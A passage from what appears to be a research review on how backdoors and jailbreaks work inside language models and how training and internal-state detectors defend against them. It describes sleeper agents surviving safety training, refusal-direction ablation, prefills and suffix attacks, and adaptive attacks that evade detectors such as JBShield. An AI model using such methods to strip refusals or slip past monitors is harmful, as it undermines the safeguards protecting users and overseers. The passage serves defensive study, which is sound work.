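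They also trained probes to distinguish French text from English. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. They classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end, where the last MLP turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 63% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues call this a latent detour, in which the signal travels along directions unrelated to those that normally mark the language. A defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss this signal.

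A simpler explanation for the probe result is that the probes detect the language of the text so far, which is English apart from three words of Latin. They were trained on sentences already in French, so they may not detect that the model is about to write French. A fairer test would use an English prompt that leads to French for an ordinary reason, such as a translation request. If the probes also output "English" there, the way the trigger produces French would look much less unusual.

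Kulumba and colleagues caution that they found no stable direction for natural French between layers 16 and 29, so the signal can't be described as at right angles to one in those layers. They rely instead on the replacement experiments, which show where the signal is but not how it relates to the model's normal representation of French.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

The third study, *LLM Forensics* by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), supplied part of that missing comparison. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on requests for translation or on random training text. They scored each feature with F1, which penalizes both missed triggers and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. To test whether the features controlled the switch, they removed them on triggered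 prompts and added them on ordinary ones.

At layer 15 of the larger model, features of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream could all detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only residual stream features gave useful control over the model's output. In the best French run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score, yet removing it changed nothing and adding it produced French only 1% of the time.

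This makes sense because one layer's attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream. Features can also appear too late to matter. After the last layer, the features most associated with the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing them did not reduce the switching at all, because they reflected a switch already determined in earlier layers.

Removing the features picked out by the trigger reduced German continuations from 92% to zero in one run, but adding them to English prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German, which made up under 1% of its training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from another autoencoder, trained on text without any triggers, made the same model write German 93% of the time. The features picked out by the trigger were the wrong ones for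 producing German.

### A new route to an old exit

The hijack and detour accounts are compatible if they describe different parts of the network. The early layers do work specific to the trigger, since ordinary text doesn't require the model to recognise those Latin words. The late heads and the last MLP are also used for ordinary French. In the middle layers, the state at the last position contains features that respond to the trigger but not to translation requests, and removing those features stops the switch to French. This supports a weaker version of the detour account than the probes suggested, because the model's ordinary signal to write French may be present alongside the trigger's own features.

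The studies disagree about the late layers. Lasnier and colleagues found influential heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues found little positive contribution between layers 8 and 30, except for an unstable one at layer 17. One team measured the probability of a particular next word, and the other measured an average preference for French words over English ones. A head that helps choose the right French word without making French more likely in general would show up only in the first measurement.

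Training seems to have built a new way of recognising the trigger and connected it to existing mechanisms for producing the behaviour. But how much a backdoor reuses existing mechanisms depends partly on its training. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences, deliberately trained its test backdoor to produce a fixed reply through internal states unlike those behind the same reply without the trigger.

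### How far a language switch can stand in for lost refusal

A language switch is seriously limited as a model of lost refusal because nothing in Gaperon opposes writing French, so the trigger only has to make French likely. A trigger that makes a chat model answer a harmful request also has to prevent a refusal. The Gaperon experiments can't show whether it would do so through suppression, non-engagement or override of the refusal signal, because they contain no equivalent of refusal.

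Backdoors may also differ in which parts of the model produce their output. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* removed selected weights to study how models produce harmful text. It found that this ability depends on a compact set of weights, shared across many kinds of harm and distinct from those behind benign abilities. A backdoor that triggers harmful text would then use different weights to produce its output than one that triggers French, but it could still reuse weights the model already has.

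In their work on Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way. Antoun and colleagues, who also studied Gaperon, expect other triggers to show the same division of roles, with some features recognising the trigger, some carrying its effect and some reflecting the result. They don't expect the layers or positions to carry over. That seems about right. Gaperon also learned its triggers during pretraining, while many studies of lost refusal add the backdoor to a finished chat model, which may leave less opportunity for new circuits to form.

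### Backdoors that remove refusal

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied refusal more directly by building models with several kinds of backdoor. One made the model answer harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and others made it print a fixed message, misjudge a text's sentiment or give unsafe advice. They ran each backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts, then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that differed most between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

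They then suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the results for the two backdoors that affect refusal.

| Feature | Harmful answers: reduction when suppressed | Harmful answers: rate when amplified, no trigger | Needless refusals: reduction when suppressed | Needless refusals: rate when amplified, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
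| 3459 | 98% | 58% | 0% | 1% |
| 25828 | 89% | 2% | 100% | 39% |
| 33881 | 98% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 40485 | 16% | 68% | 68% | 5% |
| 59906 | 56% | 72% | 30% | 3% |

Suppressing feature 25828 stopped most of the harmful answers in one backdoored model and all of the needless refusals in another. The two backdoors push refusal in opposite directions, so a feature that only weakened refusal couldn't support both. Feature 25828 more likely helps the model detect the trigger or switch to whatever behaviour the trigger calls for. Mahmoud and colleagues also suspect a general mechanism for switching between modes of behaviour, though they say its exact role is unclear.

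They also tried to prevent backdoors by removing the shared features' directions during the training that would normally plant them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the harmful-answer backdoor from 95% to 3%. Training could still have produced the backdoor through other directions, but in this setup it mostly didn't, which is some of the best evidence for reuse outside Gaperon. The method worked less well against needless refusals, perhaps because they overlap with the model's normal safety behaviour. Steering also transferred poorly to a backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly. Suppressing any one of the five features reduced that backdoor's effect by at most 42%.

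An automatic classifier counted the harmful answers, so some of the reduction may come from garbled replies rather than refusals. Counting compliance can overstate how often a backdoored model gives harmful answers. *SAFETYEDIT* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, or write fluently without providing what the user asked for.

Unlike the work above, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal signal. In Llama-2-7B, the projection onto the refusal direction was smaller when a trigger was present. That makes override less likely here, but it fits both suppression and non-engagement. Measuring how harmful the model represents the request to be, at the request's tokens, would help separate the two. This would be more informative for a trigger placed before the request than for an adversarial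 suffix, because the trigger can change how the model represents the request. Suppression is the likelier explanation when requests are plainly worded, but the measurement doesn't show that the smaller projection caused the model to comply.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can also remove a model's refusals without any trigger. Qi and colleagues found that this takes very little fine-tuning. Unlike a suffix, fine-tuning can also change the model's internal states as it processes the request, so the model could in principle lose the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

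Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the harmfulness reading. In the summary on their project page, they also report little change in the refusal reading. If so, the models complied even though their refusal signal was intact, which would be override. That would be surprising, because they had found that the refusal reading normally matches what the model is about to do.

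A much larger study points to suppression instead, at least when the training data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions usually had this effect, while mathematics and medical questions rarely did.

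Before any fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned model. A newly trained probe could have found the information wherever it had moved to, but a frozen one tests whether it is still in its original form. They measured the separation as

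d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / spread of the scores

where the spread is the pooled standard deviation, and divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did originally. The table gives the medians.

| Position of the probe | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
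|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Harmful and harmless requests remained separated at the end of the request, even in a model that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the end of the template, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the averages typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes would leave about 0.41 of the original separation, close to the median of 0.38. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to have less separation left at the template (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it answered had moved furthest.

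Fine-tuning might blur any information at the last template token, because that is where the model computes the first word of its answer. Cao and colleagues tested this with a frozen probe for whether a request was longer than average, which is unrelated to harm. The probe's separation at that token fell to 0.72 in models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in models whose refusals weakened. So some of the change is general, but the harm probe's separation fell much more in the models that refused less.

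A preserved harm reading and a reduced refusal reading are what suppression would produce. Cao and colleagues trained the second probe on harmfulness, but it is best understood as a refusal reading because the original models refused most of the harmful requests. However, they did not restore the lost separation to see whether refusals returned. The harmless requests also came from general instruction collections, so a probe could separate them from harmful ones partly by topic. It might therefore miss a decline in the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

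A backdoor that removes refusal might make the same kind of change, but only when the trigger appears. Taking Cao and colleagues' two readings on a backdoored model, with and without its trigger, would test this directly.

### What safety training leaves behind

If fine-tuning can restore harmful behaviour so quickly, safety training may never have removed it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024), an early study of the much smaller GPT-2, suggested this. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to produce less toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity, and some of these vectors promote toxic words. The training left the toxic vectors practically unchanged, and activating them could still produce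 toxic text. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to bypass these vectors, mainly by making their neurons less active.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that this explanation was incomplete. Setting the toxic neurons in the original models to their activity levels after training reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, so most of the fall came from changes elsewhere. The finding that the toxic vectors survive still stands, so a trigger or further training may be able to reconnect to them.

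Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training could remove a deliberately planted behaviour. They built the sleeper agents described earlier, which inserted vulnerabilities into code when triggered. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. The experiment is not evidence that models develop such backdoors by themselves or that many released models contain one.

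The failure likely occurs because safety training rarely includes the trigger. As Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Poisoned to Aware*, a backdoored model already refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent, so there is little for the training to correct. In terms of the Gaperon results, the features that recognise the trigger stay inactive, so the training is unlikely to change what they connect to.

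Later work has been more successful by targeting the backdoor itself. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted several backdoors together and trained one of them away using its known trigger. In 52 of 60 cases, this also cleared another backdoor, meaning that its trigger then worked less than 5% of the time. When the original triggers were unknown, removing a single backdoor added later still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. One would expect this if different triggers feed into a shared mechanism, as Mahmoud and colleagues' features suggest. However, some backdoors were much less useful to remove than others.

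Shen and colleagues instead trained backdoored models to generate their own triggers, rewarding each model for short candidates that made it misbehave. The ability to generate the right trigger appeared abruptly, within a few training steps. The researchers could then filter that trigger out of incoming prompts or train the model to respond safely to it. This training reduced the backdoors' success by 73% on average. The researchers' method assumes that the defender already knows what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

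Detection has proved less reliable than the first results suggested. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector was almost perfect on the sleeper agents. Mahmoud and colleagues built a similar one from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on their wider range of backdoors. It ranked a triggered prompt above a clean one with a probability between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the detector, where guessing would give 0.5.

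## Training that makes the refusal signal harder to suppress

If many jailbreaks work by weakening a model's refusal signal, better training should be able to protect that signal. Training could teach the model to return to a refusal later in the answer, give it several refusal signals so that losing one matters less, or connect refusal more firmly to the recognition of harm. Researchers have tried all three. Each attempt also tests whether jailbreaks work this way, because a method that strengthens one step in the refusal process should stop the attacks that disrupt that step and do little against other attacks.

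A defence also has to withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker searches for prompts that work on the newly trained model instead of reusing old ones. The model must also still answer harmless requests, since a model can resist jailbreaks just by refusing everything.

### Returning to a refusal after a harmful opening

Ordinary refusal training gives a model almost no practice at stopping once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues supplied that practice with artificial examples, each made of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, a refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal. The loss is

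−0.2 × log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) − 0.8 × log P(usual answer | harmless request)

Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is between 1 and 100. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat using 256 harmful examples. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 42% to 3% after a five-token prefill, and from 57% to 4.5% after a 40-token prefill. Since prefills work by override, the training protects against override more than suppression. It also reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes on AdvBench from 66% to 19%, probably because the agreeing opening that GCG is designed to produce helps an attacker less if the model can still refuse after it.

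These tests only used openings within the range of lengths used in training. It seems possible for a model to recover from longer ones, because *Any-Depth Alignment* found that harm became easier to detect at reinserted assistant-start tokens as a harmful answer went on.

The training barely changed the quality of ordinary answers, but later tests found that it greatly worsened responses to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

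### Why refusal concentrates in one direction

Recovery training changes what happens after the opening. It doesn't directly address the dependence on a single refusal direction, which may itself come from the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it to the habit of beginning every refusal the same way. Write v(w) for the vector that the model uses to score the word w. When training rewards a refusal that begins with the word r, the gradient at the model's last layer is

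−v(r) + Σ P(w) v(w)

summed over the vocabulary, where P(w) is the probability the model currently gives each word. Training moves the state against the gradient, and so towards v(r). If every refusal begins with the same word, every harmful request pushes the state in much the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the first words of the refusals alone, it equals one divided by the share of the most common word, so a single opening gives 1 and five equally common openings give 5. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank inside the model and made refusal harder to remove by ablating one direction. Varying the openings would be a very easy improvement, though it needs testing on larger models.

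Choosing a different standard training method does not seem to be enough. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training in three models. The method changed how the models computed refusal, but no method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving refusal correctable through small edits.

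### Training with the refusal direction removed

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced it after examining four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, in three models. On average, each attack shifted the model's state away from the refusal direction. (PAIR did so too, although *HARC* and He and colleagues found an active refusal signal under PAIR in other Llama models.)

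Yu and colleagues then left the attack in the prompt but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value for the same requests without the attack. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks without degrading the text. Because the reset restores roughly what the attacks removed, it is good causal evidence that they depend on a weak refusal signal. Like any repair of this kind, it can't distinguish suppression from non-engagement.

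During training, the software sometimes subtracts the refusal direction from the model's states on a harmful request, and the model is trained to refuse whether or not the direction was subtracted. On harmless requests, nothing is subtracted and the model is trained to answer helpfully. Because training changes the model, the software recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

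In Gemma-7B, the training cut the success rate of GCG from 61% to 12%, and that of ablating the refusal direction from 93% to 19%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced them to 55% and 44%. The training made the models only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, compliance stayed within one percentage point of the original in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. It fell from 92% to 88% in Mistral-7B, and ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

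Under ablation, the trained Llama model, like the original, still began some answers in a chatty, agreeable tone, but it then declined. Some GCG suffixes still worked, notably when they made the model switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from very different text, so the training may not have covered how refusal fails in those cases.

Later researchers had trouble confirming these results. Coalson and Hong (2026) left the method out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they could not reliably reproduce its reported performance. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried recomputing the direction during training as a variant of their own method, but ablation still defeated the resulting model 76% of the time.

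### Removing it at random

In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues therefore compute one refusal direction before training and keep it fixed, but vary where they remove it. They randomly choose whether to intervene at each layer and, if so, at each token. With both probabilities at 0.5, this removes the direction from about a quarter of the states, in unpredictable places. Later layers have to rebuild a refusal from what remains. DeepRefusal also uses Qi and colleagues' idea, with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens.

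Training Llama-3-8B with and without each ingredient gave the following attack success rates.

| Training | Refusal direction ablated | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5% | 82.7% | 62% | 58.8% |
| With harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50% | 46.7% |
| With random ablation | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50% | 5.2% |
| With both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.2% |

Training on harmful openings protected this model against prefills but hardly at all against ablation, while training with random ablation did the reverse. We would expect this if suppression and override are separate failures. Only training with both methods stopped GCG, whose suffixes weaken the refusal signal and also make the model more likely to open by agreeing.

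The CodeAttack results fit the account less well. If the model doesn't recognise harm inside a programming task, training it to refuse without the refusal direction shouldn't help much, but this training cut the attack's success rate from 59% to 5%. The model may have learned to use other signs of harm, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request in that format. Testing it on harmless tasks in the same format would show which. In Mistral-7B, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time after the full training.

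More ablation also made Llama refuse more harmless prompts. When trained with harmful openings alone, it refused 20% of 200 harmless but risky-sounding prompts. Adding ablation raised this to 28.5% at a probability of 0.5 and 49.5% at a probability of 1. Ordinary refusal training gave 39.5%, so the method compares well with that baseline at a probability of 0.5, but Xie and colleagues give no figure for the original model.

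They did test the method against adapted attacks, which computed new refusal directions in the trained models and ablated them. In Llama-3-8B, none of these attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time, even with directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method. But in Llama-2-7B, ablating a newly computed difference-in-means direction succeeded 37% of the time.

### Building successive refusal directions

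Training against the loss of one direction may only move refusal to another. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by removing every direction found so far. They borrow the term "fail closed" from security engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method.
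2. Add it to a list, and remove all the directions on the list from the model's states on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests with the directions missing. On harmless requests, remove nothing and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.
4. Return to the first step with the newly trained model, for ten rounds in all.

The second step needs some care because the directions may overlap. Suppose the first is (1, 0, 0), the second is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (3, 4, 5). Subtracting the state's full component along each would remove (3, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0), leaving (−3, 0, 5), which points backwards along the first direction. Coalson and Hong instead convert the list into perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space. If these form the columns of a matrix Q, the new state is

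x − QQᵀx

which here is (0, 0, 5), with nothing left along either direction.

The tests covered five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The searches for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were run against each trained model. The table gives averages, and its middle column covers four of the models and two ways of computing the ablated direction.

| Training | Success of six jailbreaks | Success of ablating one direction | XSTest prompts answered |
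|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| Recovery training (Qi and colleagues) | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |

Fail-closed alignment gave the best balance of these methods. Latent adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes to a model's internal states, reached 2.1% on the jailbreaks but answered only 61% of the XSTest prompts. The difference between the two methods on the jailbreaks could be due to chance.

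This training also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong report 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts, but this average obscures the size of the drop because it combines XSTest with ordinary instructions, which nearly every model answers. On XSTest alone, compliance fell from 72% to 46% in Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B, with only 50 prompts per model.

These tests also complicate Xie and colleagues' distinction between failures. Ablation defeated their recovery-trained Llama-3-8B 78% of the time, but it defeated Coalson and Hong's version only 2% or 16% of the time, depending on which direction was ablated. Coalson and Hong's model answered 26% of the XSTest prompts. It may have kept refusing under ablation because it had become prone to refusing almost anything that sounded risky. Xie and colleagues included 500 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in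 their training data, which probably limited this tendency in their model.

Recovery training hardly helped Gemma-2-9B. A jailbreak that scrambles the request still succeeded 82% of the time, and it lowered the signal along the model's refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the signal cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The model could in principle recover from a harmful opening to its response, but its refusals still depended on a signal that the prompt could remove.

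### What happened to the ten directions

Coalson and Hong measured all ten directions in the trained Llama-3-8B on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks. The first five were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. The GCG jailbreak lowered the activity of all five by 10% to 15%, while the AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks lowered that of the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%.

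Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. The attacks did weaken all five, but never enough to eliminate their signal. The GCG result is consistent with a suffix interfering with an input that many refusal routes share. If so, adding routes helps because each keeps some signal even though the attack affects them all.

The last five directions showed almost no activity on any prompt, so it would be wrong to say the model has ten working refusal signals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training produced refusal mechanisms that no single direction captures. Five of the ten directions brought compliance below 80% when added one at a time to harmless requests, and three of those brought it below 10%.

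Ablating all ten directions together raised attack success only from zero to 1%. When Coalson and Hong changed the training to remove only the newest direction in each round, ablating all ten raised it to 97%. This is strong evidence that removing the whole list during training matters. But the last round of whole-list training had taught the model to refuse with almost exactly those ten directions ablated, so searching for a new direction is a harder test. Ablating one newly optimised direction alone produced a 17% attack success rate on the model trained with the whole list removed.

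Prefills still succeeded 22% of the time after the training, averaged over the five models, down from 50% before it. In Llama-3-8B, they succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Redundant refusal signals evidently don't guarantee that a model will use them once the answer has begun. This is the best-tested method here because of the searches against the trained models, although none of the attacks specifically aimed to lower several refusal directions together. Coalson and Hong also did not test models that reason before they answer.

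### Connecting refusal to the recognition of harm

*HARC* targets the link between recognising harm and refusing. Its training method rewards the model for having both a high harm reading and a high refusal reading on harmful requests. If H is the cosine similarity between the state at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and R is the corresponding value for refusal just after the request, the penalty on a harmful request is

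max(0, 0.5 − H) + max(0, 0.5 − R)

A request with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it because the refusal reading is too low. On a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, H) + max(0, R), so any positive reading is penalized. The same penalties apply to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed over those tokens. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to preserve its predictions on harmless ones, with the second term weighted ten times as heavily as the first.

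The paper calls this coupling, but the formula adds two separate penalties, so a model could satisfy it by raising each reading independently, without one causing the other. Still, the two directions became more alike in the trained layers, and DAN and PAIR prompts, which were not in the training data, moved to where plain harmful requests lie. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model handles these prompts.

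A judge scored each answer's harmfulness, which *HARC* rescales to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over four attacks, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Training without the coupling penalties but with the other terms gave weaker protection. On the three attacks in that comparison, Llama's score was 0.23 without the penalties and 0.12 with them.

Applying the penalties to both the request and the answer added little robustness. In Llama, applying them to the request alone gave 0.12, and to the answer alone 0.11. *HARC* argues that using both reduces needless refusals, but the rate on XSTest was 3.5% with both and 3.9% with the request alone, a difference of about one prompt.

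The smaller models became no more cautious overall. Llama refused 3.5% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 10.9%, and about as many as before on a second test. But the larger Qwen2.5-72B's refusals on the second test rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The attacks still became much less harmful in both large models.

As in the original measurements, CodeAttack was the exception. Its score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen, and the models' internal states for its prompts stayed close to those for harmless ones. Non-engagement predicts this, because strengthening the connection between harm and refusal has little effect when the harm reading is near zero. *HARC* suggests including disguised requests among the examples used to compute the directions. That might help if the model represents the harm elsewhere, but not if it doesn't recognise the harm at all.

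*HARC* took its prompts from the attacks' published collections and did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the training. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with Coalson and Hong's, whose searches could adapt to each model. An attacker who can retrain the model has an easier way to remove the protection. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples returned the trained Llama to its original behaviour, and undoing ordinary refusal training took roughly as few. Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal states instead of strengthening refusal, still gave partial protection until about 400 examples.

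## Safeguards that do not depend on the refusal signal

*HARC*'s training did little against CodeAttack, and extra refusal signals did not protect all of Coalson and Hong's models from prefills. Strengthening refusal does little when it is never triggered or when something else overrides it. In those cases, a safeguard has to detect harm that the model's own refusals miss, or act on the harmful content itself.

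### A guard built from the model's own harm reading

Many developers screen requests with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model fine-tuned for this job. Zhao and colleagues propose Latent Guard, which needs no second model. They found that a model's internal states at the last token of a request group by harmfulness, even when the model goes on to answer. Latent Guard checks whether a new request's state is closer to those of harmful requests the model refused or harmless ones it accepted. If it is closer to the harmful group, the software can cut off the response, however weak the refusal signal is.

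Latent Guard detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All of these prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues also report good results on harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse. Kwon's measurements in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* may explain why. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, but those prompts had an average harm score of only 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts. A guard could recognise such refusals as mistakes, but it would need another way to make the model answer.

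Latent Guard should also keep working after fine-tuning that removes refusals, because such fine-tuning changes the harm reading little. This would help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The guard offers little protection for a model whose weights are public, since anyone who runs the model can leave the guard out.

The guard is likely to fail when the model doesn't represent the harm at the token the guard reads. In *HARC*'s measurements of Llama, the harm reading was near zero for CodeAttack and negative for PAIR, so a guard using that reading would probably let both through. Wrapped requests are also a problem because the guard can't easily tell where the request ends and the attack text begins. If it reads the last token of the whole message, everything the attacker wrote can influence the reading.

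A prefill can't influence a probe that reads only the prompt, because the prefill comes later. In Kwon's test, such a probe flagged every harmful request and no ordinary ones. But Kwon had trained the probe on AdvBench, and it depended on the style of AdvBench's requests. Its average score was 0.97 on those requests and 0.49 on differently worded harmful prompts from XSTest. Training on a mixture of harmful sources made the probe more sensitive, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it flagged rose from 12% to 64%. A near-perfect detection score on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard will work on real traffic.

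### Reading every layer

Newer detectors use more of the model's internal activity. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, present SIREN, which combines information from all layers. At each layer, they average the activations over all the tokens in a text and train a probe to separate harmful from harmless text. A penalty on the probe's weights pushes most of them towards zero, and SIREN keeps the few neurons with the largest weights. It then scales each layer's neurons by

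(f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f)

where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe. If the scores run from 0.70 to 0.80, a layer with 0.75 gets a weight of 0.5. A small neural network makes the final classification from the weighted neurons.

In Llama-3.2-1B, using only 571 of about 32,700 neurons gave an average F1 of 84.0 out of 100, compared with 85.7 using all of them. Across four models, SIREN averaged 85.6 to 86.7 on seven benchmarks, while guard models fine-tuned from the same four models averaged 70.7 to 83.4.

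That comparison favours SIREN, because its training data came from the same seven benchmarks. A better test used written reasoning from a benchmark that SIREN had not trained on. SIREN still did better by an average of 11.2 points for the models with about 8 billion parameters.

SIREN can also check an answer while the model is writing it, by averaging over the tokens so far. This way, it detected more harmful reasoning than a guard model designed for the purpose. This could help with non-engagement, where harm may be detectable only after the model starts answering.

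Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that SIREN may need changes where a model doesn't encode the target concept or linear probes can't separate it. Averaging over every token might also dilute a short harmful request inside a long wrapper. The benchmarks use fixed texts, so they don't show how well SIREN would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

### Looking for an abnormal refusal signal

Another kind of detector looks for signs of the attack itself. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that models still represent harm at the end of a jailbreak prompt, but that the jailbreak adds a second component associated with words such as "sure". JBShield flags a prompt when it finds both components. It then strengthens the harm component and weakens the second, so that the model can write its own safe answer. Across five models and nine attacks, JBShield reduced the attacks' average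 success rate from 61% to 2%.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, showed that attacks adapted to JBShield could often evade it. They built a new detector for Llama-3-8B, which measures the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. These 15 numbers form a profile, f. From plain harmless prompts, the detector learns an average profile μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new prompt from this group is

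d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

and the detector calculates the distance from plain harmful prompts in the same way. It flags a prompt that is far from both groups.

When the reading is a single number, d is its distance from a group's average in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.1 and harmful ones 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful prompt's reading to 0.3 puts it a suspicious four standard deviations from both averages. A plain harmful prompt at 0.48 looks normal, so the detector doesn't flag it and the model has to refuse it. This safeguard therefore still depends on refusal for plain requests, but it can use a weakened refusal signal as evidence of an attack.

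With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had evaded JBShield, and every prompt from five of nine standard attacks. It needs no jailbreak examples to learn from, while JBShield needs 30 for each type of attack. However, it caught only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, whose fluent text produces profiles close to those of harmless requests. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time using suffixes, but its failure rate can be higher on other attacks, since 42% of the PAIR prompts got past it without any adaptation.

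Two of the attacks the detector caught perfectly were requests in Base64 and requests translated into Zulu. It was calibrated on ordinary harmless instructions, so a harmless request in Zulu might look equally abnormal, and the 5% false-alarm rate doesn't cover such requests.

### Disrupting harmful content

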